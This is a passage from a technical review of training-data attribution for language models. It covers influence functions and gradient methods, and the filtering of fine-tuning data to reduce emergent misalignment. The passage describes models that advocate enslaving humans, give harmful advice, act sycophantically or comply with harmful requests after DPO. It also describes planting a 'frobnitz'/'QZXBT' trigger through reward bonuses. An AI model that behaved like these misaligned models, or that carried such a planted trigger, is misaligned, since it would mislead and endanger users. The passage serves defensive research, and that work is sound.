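Repetition and distractors reduced performance the most. On the function task, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 50 lowered the share TRAK found from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent, and the share EK-FAC found from 70 to 45 per cent. Distractors reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. The number of facts mattered less. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the right documents. Real questions may not have such a distinctive word in common with the right documents.

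Yu and colleagues traced the problem to individual tokens. A document's influence score sums the contributions of all its tokens, but only a few of them may express the fact. Those few can also have tiny gradients, because a token's loss gradient is 1 − p times the size of its log-odds gradient, where p is the probability the model gives the token. The loss gradient therefore shrinks as p approaches 1.

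Suppose a document has 100 tokens. The model gives the answer token a probability of 0.99, and that token's log-odds contribution is 10. Each of the other tokens has a probability of 0.5 and a log-odds contribution of +1 or −1 at random. When influence is measured on the loss, the answer token contributes 0.1, while the other tokens typically add up to about 5 in either direction. When it is measured on the log-odds, the answer token contributes 10 and the others add up to about 10 in either direction. If only the highest-scoring token counts, this document scores 10 and a document without the answer scores 1.

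Yu and colleagues made both changes, usually keeping the ten highest-scoring tokens. The table shows the share of correct documents that gradient dot products found with 50 documents per fact plus distractors.

| Tokens included | Loss gradients | Log-odds gradients |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1% | 35% |
| Ten highest-scoring tokens | 30% | 100% |

Across all settings, the two changes together raised the average share by 35 percentage points (TrackStar) to 72 (gradient dot products). The changes mattered more than curvature on the function task, where gradient dot products did about as well as EK-FAC once both used the new scoring.

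The log-odds result appears to conflict with the findings of Chang and colleagues, who partly blamed log-odds gradients for TRAK's failure at fact tracing. The results may differ because the kinds of text differ. In ordinary web text, many of the tokens a model predicts confidently are word endings or parts of common phrases. A model fine-tuned on repeated invented facts also predicts the answers confidently. Log-odds gradients might therefore help with fine-tuning data but add noise in a pretraining corpus, though nobody has tested this directly.

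Yu and colleagues also ran a removal test, which is stronger evidence than retrieval. They fine-tuned models on real facts, removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained with eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8 per cent with standard TRAK and by 40 per cent with TRAK using log-odds gradients. With both changes, the fall rose from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC and from 7 to 23 per cent for gradient dot products. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference here. EK-FAC did much better than gradient dot products, so the advantage of curvature returned when the test measured effects on a retrained model instead of matches to known documents.

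### Indirect evidence for grammar

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used retraining to study documents that affect what a model learns about a rule without stating it. Language models can learn a grammatical construction even when filters remove every sentence that contains it, so other sentences must help. The researchers looked for these sentences using five models of 67 million parameters, each trained from different starting weights on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

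They studied 15 grammatical phenomena. The query was a smooth measure of how strongly a model preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones, averaged over a few hundred pairs. For each phenomenon, they ranked every training sentence by EK-FAC influence, discarded direct examples and took the top 60,000 that remained, about 2.5 per cent of the data. They then retrained the model without these sentences, using the same starting weights and data order, and tested it on sentence pairs not used in the ranking.

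Many sentences are useful for grammar in general, so removing any 60,000 could do some harm. For comparison, the researchers also removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy by 3 to 44 percentage points more than removing the random ones, with a median of about 12, and the difference held in every model and for every phenomenon. It also did more harm than removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

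Sentences influential for a phenomenon often shared part of its structure. One test measured whether the model preferred "themselves" to "itself" in a sentence about patients "who can sell some couch". One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," has the reflexive and the subject it refers to, but not the clause between them that makes the test hard.

For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing 60,000 of those examples at random did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. This doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more overall, because the researchers removed the most influential indirect sentences but a random sample of the direct ones. Many direct examples also stayed in the training data and could have made up for those removed.

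The researchers caution that they tested the 60,000 sentences as a group, so the experiment does not show that any one of them mattered or that the scores predict the size of an effect. They also did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed. The largest drops were generally on phenomena that the models had barely learned, where removing the sentences may only have changed the models' preference for the test's particular sentence templates. The validation took 270 training runs, which limits the approach to small models.

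Selective unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model, is one way to avoid so much retraining. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026) uses it to check TrackStar scores averaged over 576 groups of pretraining text, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. Like the tail-patch test, unlearning alters a model that has already trained on the data, so it can give a different result from pretraining without that data.

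### From pretraining data to a fine-tuned model

Most people use models that developers have fine-tuned after pretraining. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, derived a formula that connects a fine-tuned model's answer to a pretraining document. They assume that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights,

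L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖².

Removing a pretraining document shifts the pretrained weights θ_pt by an amount that the ordinary influence formula estimates. The penalty then pulls the fine-tuned weights θ_ft in the same direction. Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating gives

dθ_ft = α (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ dθ_pt,

where H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The score is therefore proportional to

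∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt),

with one inverse Hessian for each stage. Bao and colleagues approximate both with EK-FAC. The published formula omits the factor α, which doesn't affect the ranking but does affect the predicted size of the effect. With α = 0.0001, the largest value they considered, fine-tuning would preserve only about 1 per cent of a shift along a direction with curvature 0.01.

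Real fine-tuning has no such penalty, but it stays near the pretrained weights because it starts there and stops early. In the two pairs of models that Bao and colleagues checked, fine-tuning moved the weights by at most 8 per cent of their original norm. This supports the assumption that the two sets of weights are close, but it does not test whether the formula correctly predicts how a change in pretraining affects the fine-tuned weights.

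They tested the method on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by searching for sentences that state a fact. With damping of 0.000001 or less, the method retrieved these sentences better than BM25, gradient dot products or an influence function that used only the fine-tuned model did. With damping of 0.0001, the three gradient-based methods performed similarly. The comparison tested retrieval and did not retrain the model, so the better scores do not establish that the method predicts what the model would output if it had been trained without a given document.

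Bao and colleagues also asked dolly-v2-3b, a model with about 3 billion parameters, where fortune cookies came from, and it answered China. They selected the Wikipedia articles in its pretraining data that were most similar to the query, then ranked these by influence. According to the top article, fortune cookies are not a tradition in China, and people in Kyoto, Japan, made a very similar cookie in the 19th century. Although this contradicts the model's answer, training on the article may have strengthened the model's association between fortune cookies and China. The article may also have ranked highest simply because all the articles left after the initial search were on the same subject.

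## Filtering training data to change misaligned behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples takes far less computation than pretraining it, so researchers can check attribution scores for fine-tuning data by retraining with some examples left out. In 2026 several groups did this for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow field starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when a model trained on insecure code advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice unrelated to programming (described in Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*).

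### From a judge's scores to a gradient

An influence estimate needs a query with a gradient. Researchers usually measure misalignment by sampling answers and asking another language model to score them, and the score of one sampled answer is not a smooth function of the weights. The average score over all possible answers is smooth, however. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y) and r(y) is how misaligned the answer is, the average is Σ p(y) r(y), and its gradient is

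Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y).

This is also an average over answers, so a sample of answers is enough to estimate it. The *Bergson* library uses the calculation from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. It generates several answers to each question, subtracts the question's mean judge score from each answer's score, and weights the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the result.

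Suppose the judge rates four answers for alignment from 0 to 9 and gives them 8, 8, 2 and 2. The mean is 5, so the two good answers each get a weight of −3 and the two bad ones +3. The query gradient then points towards the bad answers and away from the good ones. Anything all four share, such as being in English, largely cancels out.

### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, which EleutherAI published in September 2026, tested this kind of query by retraining. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice, using separate datasets about careers, cars and education. They then asked the model 44 questions ten times each, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out burning oil. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge rated it below 3 out of 9. Before fine-tuning, more than 95 per cent of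 the answers were aligned.

They ranked the training examples by EK-FAC influence, by gradient cosine, and by the confidence of WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text without using the model being trained. They retrained the model 12 times for each filter, using every combination of four seeds for the starting weights and three data orders. These are the results for career advice, with EK-FAC as the influence estimate.

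| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Across the three datasets, EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient cosine, so modelling the curvature added little. An example's length and training loss predicted almost nothing. Repeating the remaining data to keep the number of updates constant barely changed the results, so shorter training does not explain them.

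WildGuard was at a disadvantage because it classified every training example as unsafe, and its confidence scores were not calibrated for ranking harmful texts against each other. The researchers therefore also tested a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard detected the bad advice with an AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one) of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20 per cent of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20 per cent. A method can therefore be better at recognising bad advice without being better at finding the bad advice that has the most effect.

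The least influential examples are still bad advice. One of the ten lowest-ranked recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, while one of the ten highest-ranked tells a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Removing the mild examples from the full dataset made the model worse, but training on them alone also produced a misaligned model. An example can therefore increase or reduce misalignment depending on the rest of the data, which a fixed score per example cannot represent.

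The researchers could not explain why some examples matter more. Influential advice was more often overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate. Filtering by a language model's ratings of these properties also worked less well than filtering by influence.

### Training on one tenth at a time

To test the middle of the ranking as well as its ends, the researchers sorted the data by influence, divided it into ten equal bins and trained a model on each. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the most influential bin raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points and the least influential bin lowered it by about 20. Across the ten bins, the rate generally rose with influence, though not at every step. Sorting by WildGuard's confidence produced a similar pattern, usually with a gentler slope.

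Some of this difference comes from how well the models learned the narrow task. A model trained on the full dataset gave bad advice in the narrow field about 95 per cent of the time, while one trained on the least influential fifth did so just under 80 per cent of the time. A filter that reduces misalignment may work partly by making the bad advice harder to learn.

These experiments are good evidence that influence scores can rank groups of examples, but they don't test the score of any single example. Each bin holds about 590 examples, and shuffling their order within the bin wouldn't change the result. Removing the top 1,180 examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points, or about 0.004 points per example if the effects are additive. For an effect of that size to reach twice its standard error, with 440 independent answers per model, an experimenter would need to train about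 2.5 million models with the example and as many without it.

The query was also an average over many answers, and the researchers averaged the outcomes over 12 runs. The results therefore support using influence to choose which data to remove, but they can't show which example caused a single harmful answer from a single model. Queries built from half of the questions led to equally good filters when tested on all 44, so the choice of questions mattered little.

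### Using scores from another model

The EleutherAI researchers repeated the filtering with gradient cosine on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. Every model became misaligned after training on the bad advice, and removing the most influential fifth of the training data always left it less misaligned than removing the least influential fifth.

Which examples those were varied from model to model. On car advice, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and education advice some correlations were negative. Scores from different seeds of the same model were more consistent, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. They were also far more consistent than the rankings Lee and colleagues obtained with MAGIC from different pretraining runs. But each fine-tuning run here started from the same pretrained model, and consistent scores can still be inaccurate.

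Scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B could all be used to filter OLMo's training data, but they generally worked less well than OLMo's own scores. Scores from a model in the same family had no clear advantage over those from other families. For Qwen and Llama models, the best scores from another model sometimes came from one that differed in both family and size. A developer could use another model's scores for a first pass over the data, but the effect would probably be smaller.

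### Replacing the answer with a direction

A query based on an answer reflects the answer's wording and subject as well as the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) includes a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. The training data with the most influence on this answer, when grouped by topic, was about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

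Their alternative, Concept Influence, starts from a direction v in the network's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". For a test input x with activations a(x), the query is the dot product v · a(x), which measures how strongly the trait is active. The rest of the influence formula stays the same:

∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

with EK-FAC approximating the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues also tested two methods that need no gradients. The vector filter scores a training example by the dot product of v with the activations on its answer. Projection difference first subtracts the activations on the answer that the model would have given.

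Suppose a training answer scores 3 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 2.9. The vector filter scores the example at 3, while projection difference scores it at 0.1. The second score makes more sense if the model already answers in much the same way, because training on the example would then change the model little.

Kowal and colleagues derive both methods as approximations of Concept Influence. But the derivation substitutes the identity matrix for both the Hessian and the matrix that describes how a parameter update from one text changes the activations on another. These substitutions remove most of the formula's basis for predicting the effects of training, so the support for the two methods comes from experiments.

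For the main experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half benign and half bad: extreme opinions, medical advice, insecure code and mathematical solutions with mistakes. They removed examples according to each ranking, retrained, and had a language model rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The cheap methods also beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions. On mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong calculation may not activate an "evil" direction, even if training on many of them affects how evil the model's answers are.

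Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with projection difference and about 1,170 seconds with either gradient-based method, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

The vector filter also did best on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote to train assistants. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. These evil scores are all very low on a 100-point scale, so this is weaker evidence about misalignment than the experiments with deliberately bad data.

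### Concentrated and diffuse causes

In the bad-advice experiments, the researchers had deliberately added the harmful examples to the training data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied a problem that nobody had introduced deliberately, which arose during direct preference optimisation (DPO). In this stage of training, each example pairs an accepted response with a rejected one, and the model learns to favour the former. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, if they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

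The method compares activations in three steps.

1. For prompts where the behaviour changed, subtract the average activations on the old response from those on the new one, and average over prompts.
2. For each training pair, subtract the activations on the rejected response from those on the accepted one.
3. Rank the pairs by the cosine between their vector and the behaviour vector.

Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the rate of harmful responses by 63 per cent. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs reduced it by 78 per cent but slightly weakened mathematical ability. With 30,000 pairs removed, the method did better than a language-model judge and a gradient-based method, but it did worse than both when Goodfire removed the fewest pairs. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500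 for the judge. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with an explicit or offensive request and the rejected response refused, so a person reading them could have spotted the problem.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the same method failed on sycophancy. They asked OLMo-3-7B factual questions, objected to its correct answers, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. DPO raised this rate from 12 to 32 per cent. Removing up to 60,000 of the 260,000 training pairs did not substantially reduce it.

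None of the pairs checked contained an overt example of the behaviour. The useful explanation is which models wrote the responses. About half the dataset paired accepted responses from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with rejected responses from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, while reversing the labels gave 0.6 per cent. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect, so a filter that left 200,000 was unlikely to remove it. If the pairs are nearly interchangeable, even perfect influence scores would not identify a small set to delete.

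*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar failure for general habits that OLMo 3 picked up during fine-tuning. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". Yet the model did not say "Your feelings are valid" less often after 10 per cent of the data was removed, whether the data was chosen by EK-FAC, probes, activations or a language-model judge. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone reproduced most of the habits. One explanation is that earlier training had already formed an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning data can bring out.

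Its tests on emergent misalignment seem to contradict the EleutherAI result. The training data combined 6,000 risky financial answers with 6,000 benign documents. Removing half the data with a language-model judge eliminated misalignment, while removing half with EK-FAC left a misalignment rate of about 12 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for random removal. The two results could differ because different amounts of data were removed. A filter that deletes half of this mixture can remove almost every bad example just by recognising them, but one that deletes only a fifth has to leave many behind, so it needs to find those with the most effect.

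Gradients can sometimes connect texts that look unrelated. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. It compared the gradients of their harmful answers about other subjects with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. Gradient similarity separated the two kinds of code with an AUC of 0.865 on a Mistral model, but only 0.604 on a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then scored the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by similarity to unsafe answers. Removing the top 20 per cent reduced the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22 per cent, more than filtering with a language-model judge did, and largely preserved the models' other abilities.

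### Persona features and web documents

Vetter and colleagues asked which pretraining documents might cause emergent misalignment. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features became more active after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice than after fine-tuning on good advice. Strengthening one of these features in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

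They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated such features. The top documents often described villains, domination or people taking violent revenge. To test whether this content causes misalignment, Vetter and colleagues turned highly ranked documents into questions and answers in two ways and fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B at the same learning rate.

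| Training answers | Misaligned | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly edited web documents | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| AI-written answers based on those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| AI-written answers based on random documents | 4.0% | less than 10% |

AI-written answers based on the documents caused more misalignment than those based on random documents, so the documents' content mattered. The human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment, so the format or style of the answers mattered too. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational, because a document that strongly activates a feature may not have helped to create it. They also had to use a public corpus because the models' own pretraining data are secret.

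### Filtering individual tokens

A filter can also remove parts of a document. *Bergson* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly biosecurity-related text, and used MAGIC to score each token's influence on a biosecurity benchmark. Retraining without the top 10 per cent of tokens raised the loss by 0.062, whereas removing a random 10 per cent raised it by 0.003.

The 21-fold difference is good evidence that the top-ranked tokens mattered as a group. The effect was modest, because a rise of 0.062 in the loss lowers the probability of a correct answer by about 6 per cent on average. *Bergson* doesn't report how many more questions the model got wrong, or whether any single token had the effect its score predicted.

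### When the model generates its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, a model samples answers, receives rewards for them, updates its weights and then samples again. Removing one answer changes the update, which changes the answers the model generates in later rounds. Attribution methods normally assume a fixed dataset, so they leave out the effect on later answers.

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers show some behaviour, and each rewarded example of it raises that share by half a percentage point. A round of 100 answers contains about ten examples, which raise the share to 15 per cent. The next round then contains about 15, which raise it to 22.5 per cent. If the developer removes one example from the first round, the share reaches 14.5 per cent after that round and 21.75 per cent after the second. The gap grows from 0.5 to 0.75 points because the second round contains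 fewer examples to reward.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu and Wu, 2025) introduced attribution for this kind of training, but explained each checkpoint only by the most recent batch of data. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer's effect over several rounds, including how it changes later samples. Its estimator follows a small change in the weights forward through training, much as unrolling does, and adds a term for how that change alters the data the model will collect.

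They tested it on two simulated walking robots by retraining over two rounds and letting the altered model collect new data. The table gives the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Following the later updates helped, while the sampling term made almost no difference. But changes in sampling have little time to build up over two rounds, and Liu, Tang and colleagues leave open when the term would matter. Even the full estimator's LDS was low, at about 0.2.

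The scores were still accurate enough to improve training. On six control tasks, filtering out the samples with the most harmful estimated effects reduced the new data needed to reach a given performance by an average of 43 per cent. The same filter made it more than three times faster to train GPT-Neo 2.7B to produce less toxic text. As with bad advice, a noisy ranking can be useful for choosing groups of examples.

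### A planted behaviour that attribution failed to trace

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, October 2026) introduced BehaviorTrace, a test in which the cause of a behaviour is known. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". He first taught the model the association by briefly fine-tuning it on ten examples. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, some answers containing "QZXBT" received a large bonus reward. The task was to find those answers among all the sampled ones.

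Retraining confirmed the cause in an earlier, similar set-up. Removing the answers that had received the bonus lowered the model's response to the trigger by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

The first attribution test used one gradient per training step. The table gives precision, the share of the top-ranked answers that had received the bonus.

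| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style estimate | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Gradient length alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

All three rankings did more than four times as well as chance, but gradient length, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well as the estimators. It did so because the bonus created differences in reward, and the steps that contained it therefore tended to have large gradients. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of each group of answers and divides by the standard deviation, so four answers with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 8 have weights of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73 in the update. If all four have the same reward, every weight is zero and the group does not contribute to the update.

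The rankings therefore identified the steps in which the model learned something, rather than the answers that taught it the behaviour. Among those steps, every method did about as well as chance and could hardly have done better, because all the answers in a step shared one gradient and so received the same score.

For the second test, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each answer at step 100, using newly generated answers because the training logs did not include the original text. By then, 82 to 93 per cent of the answers contained "QZXBT", so an answer without it was unusual for the model. Ranking answers by their probability under the model worked at least as well as any gradient method. These are the AUCs after correcting for that probability.

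| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient length | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Only the length of the gradient worked with seed 0, and only its direction worked with seed 1. Generating a new set of answers from the seed 1 model lowered the AUC for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, close to chance. A researcher who ran the experiment once could have concluded either that the method worked or that it didn't.

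The failure may not extend to every estimator. Nautiyal tested only gradient cosine and gradient length on separate answers, not EK-FAC. The second test also measured whether a method could recognise answers containing the word, rather than how much each answer had contributed to the behaviour.

Single tokens gave a more consistent result. The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.30 with a query built from the word as it appeared in the model's real answers. When Nautiyal built the query by placing the word at the start of an invented reply, the cosine was between −0.11 and 0. As with the invented facts that Yu and colleagues tested, the other tokens in an answer can hide this signal. Scoring tokens separately might therefore help trace a behaviour that depends on one distinctive word, but a developer investigating sycophancy would not know which tokens to score.
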